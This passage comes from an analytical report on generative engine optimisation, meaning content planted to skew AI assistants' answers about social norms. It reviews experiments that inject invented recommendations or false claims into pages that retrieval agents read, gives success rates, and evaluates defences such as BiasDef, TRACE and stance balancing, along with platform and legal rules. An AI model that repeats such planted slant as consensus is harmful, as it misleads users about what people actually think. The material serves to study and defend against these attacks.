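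Qiu and colleagues looked for this loop in real ChatGPT conversations and found sustained drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions were released, though in some cases variety increased over time. The finding concerns models that learn through training, and a drop in variety doesn't show that anyone's idea of acceptable behaviour changed.

With retrieval, the loop can continue without a new model. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) make a similar point, that AI wording in general can spread through people and institutions even if no model is trained on it again. They cite estimates that by late 2024, AI had helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones.

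The text that people write with AI may also carry its slant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted writing assistant expressed its view more often, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares posts before and after a model improves the writing, and describes biases in the resulting opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies with 2,939 writers. Readers perceived the same people's political opinions differently when AI had helped with the text, even though the writers had edited and approved it. A later search may therefore return a distorted record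 of what people think, even if nobody planted any content.

No one appears to have observed the whole loop, in which a planted claim about a norm skews an assistant's answers, people change their behaviour, and new pages then change the answers further. Researchers have tested the steps separately, on different people and subjects, and a weak effect at any step could stop the loop. The loop would also be hard to recognise, because researchers must, as Liapis and Panagopoulos stress, separate change caused by machines from change that would have happened anyway. If silent recording became more common next year, the cause could be skewed answers or simply higher sales of notetakers.

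## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

In laboratory systems, two published defences undo most of the slant that planted documents cause in answers to contested policy questions, and they add about a second or less to each answer. On a norm that most people agree about, either defence could make an accurate answer worse. Arif and colleagues tested a defence that retrains models on norms, but the retraining also made the models slightly worse at using true information.

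A developer can keep some pages out of the search, act on the retrieved pages before the model reads them, or act on the finished answer.

### Blocking the sites where anyone can post

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who found that research agents repeatedly fetch the same few user-written pages, also tested how easily someone could exploit this. For each topic, they added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to one such page. To avoid misleading real users, they posted nothing online and instead altered the search results before they reached the agent.

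Between 22% and 37% of the reports mentioned the invention, depending on the agent. When the search had returned the altered page, 38% to 51% did. In these reports, the rate varied widely by subject, with each agent mentioning an invented roadside-assistance service at least 45% of the time and an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements and experimental drugs, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

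Blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, stops this attack. Zhang and colleagues tried this on one agent. The number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, arguing that reports lose first-hand experience and that such scores barely reflect this loss. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

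Blocking forums probably removes more useful information about norms than about products, because forums are among the few places where people say what bothers them. It also doesn't remove the guides that notetaker companies publish on their own websites.

### Spotting pages written for assistants

Another option is to filter out pages optimised for assistants, wherever they appear. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called GEOFlagBench, which contains 3,200 texts on health, finance, technology and travel. The researchers produced 2,000 of them by applying eight kinds of optimisation. The other 1,200 are ordinary pages written by people, polished by AI or written by AI.

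Several detectors seemed to do well. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 would mean that it caught every optimised page and flagged nothing else. But it had partly learned to detect AI writing, and it flagged about 62% of unoptimised AI-written pages, compared with about 7% of ordinary human-written pages. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, caught only 7% of the pages that people had optimised by hand.

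Chu and colleagues improved on this by training a detector on pairs of texts to raise its score when they optimised a page and keep it about the same when an AI only corrected the grammar. This raised the F1 score to 0.94 and reduced the false alarm rate on unoptimised AI-written pages to about 12%.

They then ran the detector on 10,095 live pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of them, including 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 Wikipedia pages. Among the fifth of pages with a usable modification date, the share flagged rose from 7% for 2024 to 16% for 2026. Some of this rise may reflect the spread of AI writing, since the detector still raises more false alarms on AI-written pages.

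Even a perfect detector of this kind would only identify optimised pages, whether or not they were slanted. It could flag a health service's page for putting a short answer under each heading, but it would miss a one-sided essay by someone who had never heard of GEO. If a practice is new, the flagged pages might also be most of what has been written about it. A flag is therefore more useful as information about a page than as a reason to remove it.

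### Looking for something wrong with the page

After a search returns pages, a filter can check them for signs of manipulation. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, tested such filters on 247 questions. For each question, they took five web pages and rewrote one in two ways. One rewrite made the page more attractive to assistants without changing its facts, and the other also inserted a false claim. Three openly available models then answered each question using the five pages.

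With no filter, the false claims had an average success rate of 55.7%, counting a hedged claim as half a success. Two widely used safety filters, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3, lowered this only to 54.0% and 52.5%. They screen for harmful content, such as threats or dangerous instructions, and a fluent page with a false claim about a product contains none of this.

The paper also warns that a filter can strengthen an attack by removing pages that contradict the planted content. With Granite Guardian in place, Llama 4's answers got worse on 74 questions and better on 57. This effect is possible in principle, but these figures are poor evidence for it. The filter removed only about 17 passages in the whole test, so it can't have caused most of the 131 changes, which were probably random variation between runs.

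A small detector that Zheng and colleagues trained for the purpose did much better, cutting the success rate by 48%, to 29.2%, while blocking 2.3% of the passages from unaltered pages. The reduction was only 32% when the false pages came from independently written instructions, and they did not test the detector against attackers who try to evade it.

The detector learned to recognise invented experts, fake citations and claims of new confirmation. It also learned to leave accurate pages alone, even when someone had optimised them. A truthful but one-sided guide to AI notetakers is that kind of page.

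Filters for odd wording also fail, because planted text can read as naturally as ordinary text. Some attacks on retrieval systems use garbled strings of words, which have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability. But when Zhang and colleagues compared 300 user-written snippets containing their planted recommendations with 300 ordinary ones, the planted snippets had slightly lower perplexity. A filter for high perplexity would therefore tend to discard ordinary snippets and keep planted ones.

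### Looking for the odd one out

Some defences compare the retrieved documents with each other. Yang and colleagues describe three of them:

- RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately, then combines the answers, so that one bad document cannot affect how the model reads the others.
- TrustRAG groups documents by meaning, looks for ones that deviate from the main groups, and then checks for conflicts with what the model already knows.
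- GRADA links documents with similar meanings and ranks them in the way Google's PageRank ranks web pages, so that well-connected documents rise and isolated ones sink.

Yang and colleagues argue that TrustRAG and GRADA may miss one-sided material, because documents for and against a practice can use the same vocabulary and discuss the same facts. Grouping by meaning would then put the opposing documents together. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They object to RobustRAG because of the computation it needs, since an answer based on five documents takes at least five runs of the model.

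All three defences also seem to need the planted documents to be a minority, which may not be the case for a new practice. If a search for notetaker etiquette returns five similar vendor guides and one survey of office workers, the survey is the isolated document, and a method like GRADA could rank it lower. RobustRAG would combine five answers that approve of silent recording with one that doesn't.

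A detector can instead treat agreement between documents as a warning sign, but it may then flag a settled norm as a manipulation campaign. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called TRACE, which finds the words in each document that most influence the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several documents. In tests on factual questions, with balanced settings, TRACE caught about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary sets of documents. The false alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three genuine documents supported the same correct answer.

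That figure rests on only 17 questions, each tried with three models, but it illustrates a general problem. As the researchers acknowledge, TRACE can't tell whether agreement between sources is honest. Twenty etiquette columns with the same advice to ask before recording would look much like twenty copies of one instruction.

### Passing on both sides

Yang and colleagues designed their own defence, stance balancing, so that it doesn't have to identify planted documents at all. It controls the mix of opinions the model reads, in four steps:

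1. The search ranks 50 documents by how closely they match the question.
2. A small classifier labels the top 20 as for, against or neutral.
3. The system passes on the two highest-ranked documents in favour, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral document. If a category is short, it looks further down, as far as the 50th document, and fills any places still empty by rank.
4. An added instruction warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced, and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side evenly.

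The researchers tested this on the 210 policy questions they had used to measure the attack. The table gives stance scores, where 0 means that supporting and opposing answers cancel out.

| Planted documents | No defence | Warning only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% of arguments | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
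| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing accounted for most of the reduction in slant. The warning alone removed 0.02 to 0.13 of the slant, and it hardly helped when the planted documents opposed the proposition. An instruction can make a model more cautious about the documents it has read, but it can't supply the arguments missing from them.

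Across both directions and all four amounts of planted material, the full method moved the score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350. The two smallest reductions, both at the lowest amount, were not statistically significant. The method also worked on four models from other companies, though their answers still leaned slightly in favour (+0.045 to +0.063) when supporting documents were planted.

The defence offsets planted documents but doesn't remove them. At the highest share of supporting documents, the model still read an average of 1.18 planted documents per question, down from 1.74.

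The defence adds little computing time. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time the model needs to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took just under a second. When nobody had planted anything, balancing raised the answers' average score for covering the relevant arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed their accuracy.

Labelling errors are the defence's main weakness on the policy questions. When supporting documents were planted, 30% of the questions had at least one of their five documents mislabelled. In a question about electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as opposed because of their hostile tone. As a result, the defence gave the model four documents in favour and none against, and raised the number of planted documents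 from three to four. The classifier could make the same mistake with a vendor's article that mocks note-taking by hand.

### A norm that 90% of people hold

Using equal quotas assumes that an even split is the right result. That is defensible for questions with no widely accepted answer, and Yang and colleagues limit their method to those. But many questions about norms do have a widely accepted answer.

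Suppose that 90% of office workers expect a host to ask before using a notetaker, and that the web reflects this. Of the 20 pages that best match the question, 17 recommend asking, two defend silent recording and one is neutral. Five pages chosen in proportion would include four or five that recommend asking. With balancing, the model instead reads two pages from each side and the neutral one. Pages defending silent recording are a tenth of the candidates, but half of the selected pages that take a side. The answer will probably describe opinion as divided.

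Under the stance score, this would count as a success. An accurate answer opposes silent recording and scores −1, while an answer that calls the matter contested scores 0. The defence would therefore appear to have removed a full point of slant, nearly three times its best result on the policy questions.

A company could exploit the quota. In a system that reads only the top five pages, a post in 48th place has no influence. With balancing, the same post gets a place whenever fewer than two higher-ranked pages share its view, because the system searches as far as the 50th document to fill the quota. The less popular the position, the fewer pages compete for those two places, so even a post that is only roughly on topic can get one.

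The warning might help a little because, under it, the model should reflect disagreement only if the question is "genuinely contested". But the model has to judge that from its training and from five documents that the system selected because they disagree.

Balancing helps in the opposite case, when one side has flooded the results. If 15 of the 20 pages come from notetaker companies and a survey that finds most workers object is in 18th place, the quota could bring the survey into the answer. A developer would therefore want to balance only some questions. The system would have to determine whether a norm is settled before processing the evidence, because planted claims that a norm is changing are meant to make a settled norm look contested.

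Quotas in proportion to public opinion would avoid the false balance, but setting them would require data on what the public thinks, and the system could give the user that data directly.

The labels are also a problem, because the classifier has to mark usage reports, surveys and opinion columns alike as for, against or neutral. Two usage reports on one side and two surveys on the other would look balanced, although they answer different questions and could all be correct.

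### Removing the passages that lean too far

Wu and Saxena built a defence called BiasDef that tries to find and discard the planted passages. It relies on a pattern in their own attack. Passages written to influence the answer to one question tend to match that question more closely than genuine pages do, and they all favour the same view.

BiasDef gives each of the 20 candidates two numbers, its similarity to the question and its polarization score, which is its position on the line from one side of the debate to the other. It then tries different cut-off points for similarity. For each one, it compares the polarization scores of the passages below the cut-off with those of the passages above it, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

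divergence = sum over all scores *y* of *L*(*y*) × ln(*L*(*y*) ÷ *R*(*y*))

*L*(*y*) is the share of passages below the cut-off that have score *y*, and *R*(*y*) is the corresponding share of those above it. If the only scores were "for" and "against", and the passages below the cut-off were evenly split while 90% of those above it were in favour, the divergence would be 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51. If both groups had the same mix, it would be 0. BiasDef picks the cut-off with the largest divergence, discards everything above it, and passes on the five most relevant passages that remain.

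Wu and Saxena prove that this cut-off separates the two groups perfectly if every planted passage matches the question better than every genuine one. In their main test, 10–12% of the planted passages did not meet that condition. BiasDef still kept all planted passages out of the top five for more than 70% of the questions.

On the controversial questions, BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 5.1 for Llama 3, 6.3 for a DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. It reduced the shift less on two other sets of questions, by a factor of 4.9 for narrower factual subjects and 2.5 for Reddit conversations. With the DeepSeek model, three existing methods that make the retrieved passages more varied left about four to six times as much bias as BiasDef did.

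The defence takes about 465 milliseconds per question. With no attack under way, it reduced the share of relevant pages that reached the top five from 0.64 to 0.56.

For norms, BiasDef has a better goal than stance balancing. If 90% of genuine pages recommend asking before recording, success means restoring the answer those pages would have produced, rather than an even split. However, restoring that answer is no improvement if the pages were out of date or mostly written by vendors.

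BiasDef's method of finding planted passages could still go wrong on a settled norm. The pages that best match the question "should I ask before using a notetaker?" may all be etiquette columns in favour of asking, while less relevant pages about meetings are more mixed. BiasDef is designed to detect this pattern, and the published procedure has no step for concluding that there was no attack, so it might discard the columns and keep the general pages. Wu and Saxena did not test such questions, so the size of the problem is unknown.

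An attacker could also write milder passages. Wu and Saxena argue that this would defeat the purpose, because milder passages shift the answer less. But a company that wants silent recording to seem ordinary may be satisfied with a small shift, and it can keep its guides mild by taking the practice for granted.

### Checking the finished answer

The last opportunity to stop an attack comes after the model has drafted an answer. Zheng and colleagues tested a check from Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails in which the model judges whether the retrieved passages support its draft, and refuses to answer if they don't. The check can miss a planted claim because the page that planted it counts as support. With one model, it blocked 12 answers based on clean pages and only 8 based on pages with false claims. With Llama 4, the attack's success rate was only 0.4%, but this was because the check refused nearly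 all answers, including 98% of those based on clean pages.

Zhang and colleagues tried comparing each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. Adding one recommendation changes too little of a report for this comparison to reveal it. Manipulating an answer about etiquette could change even less, such as replacing the word "common" with "accepted".

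A language model could also screen every retrieved passage. For the three agents, this would add an estimated 33% to 61% to the number of model calls, or 7% to 11% if it screened only user-written pages. It is not known how many planted passages the screening would catch.

### What would suit norms better?

The defences above are meant to identify which pages to trust. For a norm, it may be more useful to ask what kind of evidence each page contains and who is responsible for it. Zheng and colleagues suggest filtering by provenance (where information comes from) as future work, along with outside fact-checking and measuring how far sources disagree, but they tested none of these.

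Counting independent origins instead of pages is the defence with the most evidence, though the tests used news reports and invented facts. It prevented some errors but caused others in the experiments by Metales and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues.

For questions about norms, an assistant could group pages by their publisher's interest. Guides from five notetaker companies would then count as one interested party, even if they were written separately. This method is cruder, but it doesn't depend on detecting copies and would be easy to explain to the user.

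Chu and colleagues tested a related step, in which language models sorted the websites that optimised pages cite into three levels of accountability, using only the web address. The best model matched the human labels 85% of the time, and the two labellers agreed with each other 80% of the time. In an audit of live pages, about 69% of the citations on flagged pages led to sources with little editorial accountability or to pages that readers could not open. Unflagged pages were not audited, so it isn't clear whether this share is unusual. A source can also be identifiable and answerable for what it publishes but still want a particular answer, as a notetaker company might.

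An assistant could check claims about social norms against surveys and official rules. A good survey can show what people mind, and a recording law or an employer's written policy can establish what they must do. None of the defence studies above tested such a check. It would work least well for new practices, which need it most, because nobody may have surveyed people about them. Companies also commission surveys, so the assistant would have to look at who paid for a survey, who was asked and how the questions were worded. For example, an office worker may agree that "AI notes save time" without agreeing to silent recording.

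The assistant can tell the user when the evidence is thin. In the notetaker example, it might report that most of the pages it found come from companies that sell the product, that the only survey is two years old, and that it found nothing recent about what colleagues expect. The assistant can do this without detecting an attack or deciding whether the norm has changed, and its report would be just as accurate if the vendors turned out to be right.

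The defence studies did not test this kind of disclosure on users either. The closest evidence is the note about copied reports that made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims along with false ones. People might react to a disclosure the same way, or ignore it, particularly if it appears under every answer. An experiment could measure this by showing people the same slanted answer with and without the disclosure, then asking what they think their colleagues accept.

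## When is publishing for assistants manipulation, and who polices it?

People have long published material to change norms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called them norm entrepreneurs in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996). He argued that people often follow norms they privately dislike, so someone who speaks up can show them that others share the complaint. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), applied the idea to norms that spread between countries, such as women's right to vote. In their account, entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass, often by describing a familiar practice in new terms. Others then join quickly, and eventually people stop arguing about the norm.

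Sunstein's account also says that a norm entrepreneur can make the consequences of breaking an old norm milder, or make them seem milder. The second can mislead people. An office worker who reads that colleagues no longer mind silent recording will expect little disapproval for doing it, even if they all still mind.

Writing a page so that a machine can read it is not deceptive in itself. A charity that puts a plain answer under each heading also helps human readers. Persuasion, repetition and clear writing are all legitimate, so something else must make a page manipulative.

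### Four tests and four cases

There are four obvious candidates: whether the claims are true, whether readers can tell who is speaking, whether apparent agreement comes from independent people, and whether the page claims more support than exists. The following invented cases show how they work:

- **Campaign page:** A group of deaf workers argues under its own name that colleagues should accept notetakers without being asked each time. It says that most people still want to be asked.
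- **Funded guide:** An association of notetaker companies pays for a guide to meeting etiquette. The usage figures are accurate, and a line at the end names the funder.
- **Copied sites:** Fifty websites with different names republish the guide without that line.
- **Paid posts:** An agency pays forum members who really use a notetaker to mention that they never announce it.

| Case | Are the claims true? | Is the speaker disclosed? | Are the voices independent? | Is the support stated fairly? |
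|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign page | Yes | Yes | One voice, presented as one | Yes |
| Funded guide | Yes | Yes, in small print | One voice, presented as one | Use may pass for approval |
| Copied sites | Yes | No | No | One guide looks like fifty |
| Paid posts | Yes | No | No | Paid remarks look spontaneous |

Truth alone can't separate these cases, because all four pass. It would also condemn a campaigner who honestly misremembers a survey.

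A disclosure requirement covers the copied sites and the paid posts, but it doesn't stop a company from lying under its own name. A disclosure can also fail to reach the user, as the Hanover Institute's funding notice might. Some people, such as an employee who objects to the boss's notetaker, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A rule could allow for this by requiring people to disclose payment but not their names.

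Whether posts were written independently is a poor test of open campaigns. If a trade union asks 200 members to post about being recorded at work, the posts will share phrases, but all 200 people may really mind being recorded. Copying can also happen without any plan. Thinktank's *AI spam* (2026) describes an experiment by Lily Ray, a search specialist, who published an article about a Google update that never happened. Google's AI Overviews picked it up within days, and other sites republished it. Ray concluded that "Repetition is treated as consensus". The sites that repeated the story may not have meant to deceive anyone.

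The most relevant test for norms is whether a page overstates support, because it separates "people should accept this" from "people now accept this". But a publisher can pass the test by implying the claim instead of stating it. Fifty copied sites can give the impression that most people agree without any of them saying so. The level of support for a new practice may also be unknown, so an optimistic campaigner and a cynical vendor could write the same sentence about it.

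A better test for norms, which combines the last three, is whether the publisher hides something that would lower a reader's estimate of how many people independently hold the view. The copied sites hide their common author and the paid posts hide the payment, but the campaign page hides nothing. The funded guide is borderline, depending on how easily readers can find the funder's name. Truth still matters for claims about health or law. Outsiders will often struggle to apply this test because they can't see what a publisher is hiding.

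### A proposal to govern the answers

In their position paper on the risks of GEO, Wen and colleagues separate benign from malicious publishers mainly by truthfulness. Both want visibility, but malicious publishers invent statistics and endorsements or plant commands to get it. But the paper's main concerns also apply to accurate pages.

Influence is concentrated because many people rely on a few assistants, so a small change that lifts a page into the top-ranked results can affect many answers at once. Users can't challenge the selection because they never see the pages that were left out.

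To show how sensitive the selection is, the researchers put 30 questions and a paraphrase of each to seven OpenAI and Google models. They compared the websites cited in each pair of answers using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (websites cited in both answers ÷ websites cited in either answer)

If two answers cite five websites each and share two, they cite eight in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 2 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The average distance ranged from 0.13 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash. With the three Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of websites cited.

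The test compared each question with a paraphrase but not with a repeat of the same question. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sources also change when the wording stays the same, so the paraphrasing may explain only part of the difference. The result also partly weakens the worry about concentration, because if a small change in wording replaces most of the sources, a single planted page will reach fewer of the people who ask about its subject.

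The paper's other main concern is undisclosed commercial influence. American consumer-protection rules require labels on advertisements, but GEO puts promotion into the sources an assistant uses, and the assistant then presents it as advice. Companies that hide their promotion can do better than those that label it, which encourages others to hide theirs.

Wen and colleagues propose several remedies:

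- Assistants would show why they chose their sources and offer an answer based on other evidence.
- Regulators would require companies to explain in general terms how their systems select sources.
- Auditors would put the same questions to several assistants every day for two weeks, then weekly.
- Assistants would label answers that rely on commercially connected sources.

To avoid false alarms, the labels would appear only where there are clear signals, such as a sponsorship tag in a link or a code that earns the publisher a commission. A notetaker company that tags its sponsored links would get a label, while one that pays forum members to promote it would not. The labels would therefore strengthen the incentive to hide sponsorship, which the researchers warn about. The researchers also want platforms to demote covert promotion, but platforms would first have to detect it.

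Labels can also make readers distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues accept this risk. They suggest testing the wording in experiments and adding a note that a commercial connection does not make a claim wrong. Even a well-designed label for commercial connections would not flag content from a government or campaign group with nothing to sell.

The audits look more useful for norms, because nobody has to judge a publisher's motives. They are also cheap, with the paper's estimates running from $50 for 10,000 searches to $975 for 30,000 searches with written answers. Regularly recording assistants' answers about a hundred workplace practices would supply the "before" measurements that the audits of state propaganda lacked.

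### The communications trade's own principles

Agencies that sell GEO have started to write standards for it. AMEC (2026), an international association for measuring communication, launched its GEO Principles in Dublin on 20 May. Under the principles, practitioners should use repeatable prompts, document their methods and state their limitations. They should also treat an assistant's answers as a rough guide and not rely on any single score.

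Thinktank, a communications agency, summarises the ethical part as a commitment to accurate, useful and verifiable information, without disguised promotion or manipulation. This commitment would rule out the copied sites and paid posts but probably not the funded guide.

The principles mostly concern how an organisation appears in answers. An agency could measure this correctly while its campaign made answers about a norm less accurate. Most of the people who led the work also came from agencies with an interest in the market. Oakley, who contributed to the principles, said they validated the approach of the GEO consultancy that Hotwire sells. Practitioners know the subject best, but they have little reason to write a rule against their own services.

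Trade codes are also weak on enforcement. The Global Alliance, a federation of public relations associations, formally adopted a general code of ethics in May 2026. According to its *Ethical PR*, the federation leaves enforcement to its members, many of which prefer education.

### What forums and search engines forbid

The websites that host planted posts have their own rules. Reddit bans spam and manipulated content, and Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who pays them. As the peptide case showed, enforcing such rules depends on moderators recognising accounts that try to look ordinary.

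Google's rules reach further because they apply to every page its search can show. On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) also notes that it introduced no new rules. Pages that break the spam policies can rank lower or disappear from the results.

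The copied sites are the clearest violation of Google's rules, which forbid republishing other sites' content without adding anything and creating multiple sites to hide the scale of an operation. The rules also forbid spammy forum posts, as well as links bought with money or goods unless those links are tagged so that Google knows not to count them.

Google's rules are less clear on paid remarks without a link. Google tells website owners that "inauthentic mentions" are less helpful than they seem, but that advice does not ban them. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google compared buying mentions to buying links, which its systems detect and ignore. In July, Google added a guideline on fake reviews and undisclosed incentives, but it applies to review snippets in search results, not to forum conversations.

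The funded guide would usually be allowed on the association's own website. On a newspaper's website, Google accepts sponsored articles meant for the newspaper's readers, but not articles placed there mainly to benefit from the newspaper's ranking. In the European Economic Area, Google may rank such an article separately from the rest of the newspaper, but it does not apply the penalty it uses elsewhere.

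Most of these rules depend on a page's purpose and its value to users. They suit content about social norms better than fact-checking would, because a publisher can break them without writing anything false. But they require Google to infer motives, and Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers* (2026) points out that Google has not defined the line between earning a mention and engineering one.

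Google's policy doesn't bind other assistants. Bridgehead Communications' *Retrieved, Ranked, Cited* (2026) reports that in February Microsoft expanded the list of abuses in its Bing guidelines to include hidden instructions and language engineered to trigger citations. Read broadly, the second category could include much of the advice GEO agencies sell.

### Advertising law, sanctions and the EU's digital rules

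In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires people paid to recommend a product to disclose the payment if their audience would not expect it. A 2024 rule also bans fake reviews and forbids companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. EU consumer law forbids sellers from posing as consumers or hiding that they paid for an article promoting a product.

A forum member paid to recommend a notetaker should therefore disclose the payment. The rules are less clear for someone paid to say that nobody announces recordings any more, because the remark helps to sell notetakers but doesn't recommend a product. Consumer law applies even less to a campaign group that has nothing to sell.

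The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, closes part of this gap. It requires paid messages designed to influence elections or legislation to carry labels naming the sponsor. The regulation could cover an industry campaign against a recording law, but probably not a campaign to make recording feel normal.

Sanctions target named organisations. Since 2022, the EU has banned the distribution of content from RT, Sputnik and a growing list of other Russian outlets, and the ban extends to companies that help to distribute it. The law seems unsettled on whether an assistant helps to distribute an article by summarising it or linking to it. A separate measure, the asset freeze, forbids companies to provide an organisation with money or other resources, but does not in itself stop a chatbot from reading the organisation's free website. Lists of names are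 also easy to evade, since a network like Pravda can publish copies at new addresses.

The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms and search engines, not on people who publish web pages. Services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to public debate. Their assessments must consider deliberate manipulation of the service. The Commission has designated Google Search and Bing, so the duties plausibly cover AI answers shown inside them. A separate assistant has the same duties only if the Commission designates it too.

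The Act also requires platforms to give users a way to mark commercial posts. But a misleading page about etiquette is usually legal, so a platform has no general duty to remove it. Regulators are more likely to see a systemic risk in, for example, planted claims about whether people accept vaccination than in claims about meeting etiquette.

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally, so it doesn't cover someone who writes a misleading page by hand. The Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but an assistant that repeats a vendor's claim without detecting that it is misleading doesn't fit that ban well. Publishers must disclose that a text is AI-written if it informs the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text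 and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a company could avoid disclosure by having an employee check its guides.

The AI Act could still help with audits. Wen and colleagues suggest adapting its regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision, to give researchers controlled access to assistants' searches. In their Demos report, which is mainly concerned with hostile states, Miller and colleagues also make recommendations to government and AI companies.

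### Fines in China

China has already punished GEO vendors. The state broadcaster's exposé on 15 March 2026 started the crackdown, and regulators and experts then warned of "AI data poisoning" (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, written for advertising lawyers, read the programme as a sign that regulators were paying new attention to GEO.

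In June, officials in Beijing fined a vendor called Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. According to *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026), they found six award plaques in the company's office that came from bodies with no legal registration and had cost it 2,400 yuan. Its website showed an invented AI search result that gave the company a score of 99.6 and a market share of 49%. Baifu had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising and spread them through media intermediaries to improve its position in AI searches. The company accepted the fine but said the problem lay in its advertising, not its services.

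Officials in Shenzhen fined another vendor the same amount in October, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The company tested which kinds of content AI models tended to use, then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false advertising under China's law against unfair competition.

Both cases involved invented facts, so neither shows what would happen to an accurate but one-sided guide. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law researchers at Nankai University, argue that promotion to AI systems is legal in principle and that frequent posting does not by itself make it illegal. But they count selective and repetitive claims as possible "poisoning" even when no single claim is plainly false. They think existing law can apply to such a campaign, but that it is still hard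 to judge the overall impression it creates, identify improper technical interference and link the posts to assistants' answers.

What a regulator must prove depends on the charge. Chen and Zhu say that for invented ratings, it doesn't have to show that an assistant repeated them or a customer believed them. A charge of disrupting an AI service requires evidence of how the company interfered and what effect it had, and one bad answer is not enough. IT之家 reports that the Beijing regulator thought Baifu had interfered with the normal operation of AI search. On Chen and Zhu's reading, a false citation alone would not prove this.

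Industry groups and platforms have acted as well. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) lists the China Advertising Association and the social platform Xiaohongshu among those starting work on standards and enforcement. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that China now has voluntary GEO standards on metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation. On 17 October, DeepSeek announced that its new search service for developers would filter out GEO manipulation. The commentator 寻空 (2026) cautions in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that the filter may not recognise every attempt.

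Enforcement has shown little sign so far of shrinking the trade. 北京青年报's investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (June 2026) found that the March exposé had made more people aware of these services. Vendors that once offered to influence models' answers were now more often promising to improve the "accuracy" of models' understanding of a brand. The fines are also small for a company with many clients.

### Who can see what happened?

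Suppose a notetaker company hires an agency to pay for forum posts about silent recording. Several parties could intervene, but each sees only part of the operation.

| Who can act | What they can do | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Company and agency | Refuse the work, disclose payment, correct the posts | Every copy and every answer that used them |
| Forum | Remove posts, ban accounts, require disclosure | Payments made elsewhere |
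| Search engine | Demote pages, ignore paid links | Whether a forum member was paid for an unlinked remark |
| Assistant maker | Exclude or label sources, describe weak evidence | The contract behind a post |
| State | Demand records, impose fines, require audits | Campaigns that nobody reports or investigates |

Chen and Zhu would put the main responsibility on a client that orders or knowingly tolerates false claims. An agency that invents the claims, or knowingly helps, could also be liable. They think the liability of an assistant's maker should depend on what the maker controlled and whether it was at fault. The maker would not be automatically liable for every false source the assistant cites, nor would it be excused just because its technology is neutral.

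They also want clients and agencies to keep records of what they published, where and when, and platforms to keep what records they reasonably can. These records would help most with accurate posts, since an investigator may find nothing wrong until they learn of the payment. They would also help agencies find and correct every copy.

### The risk to unpopular causes

Rules against planted norms can also catch honest campaigns, especially small ones. A detector could easily mistake the few similar pages of a new movement like the early Mothers Against Drunk Driving for a marketing operation.

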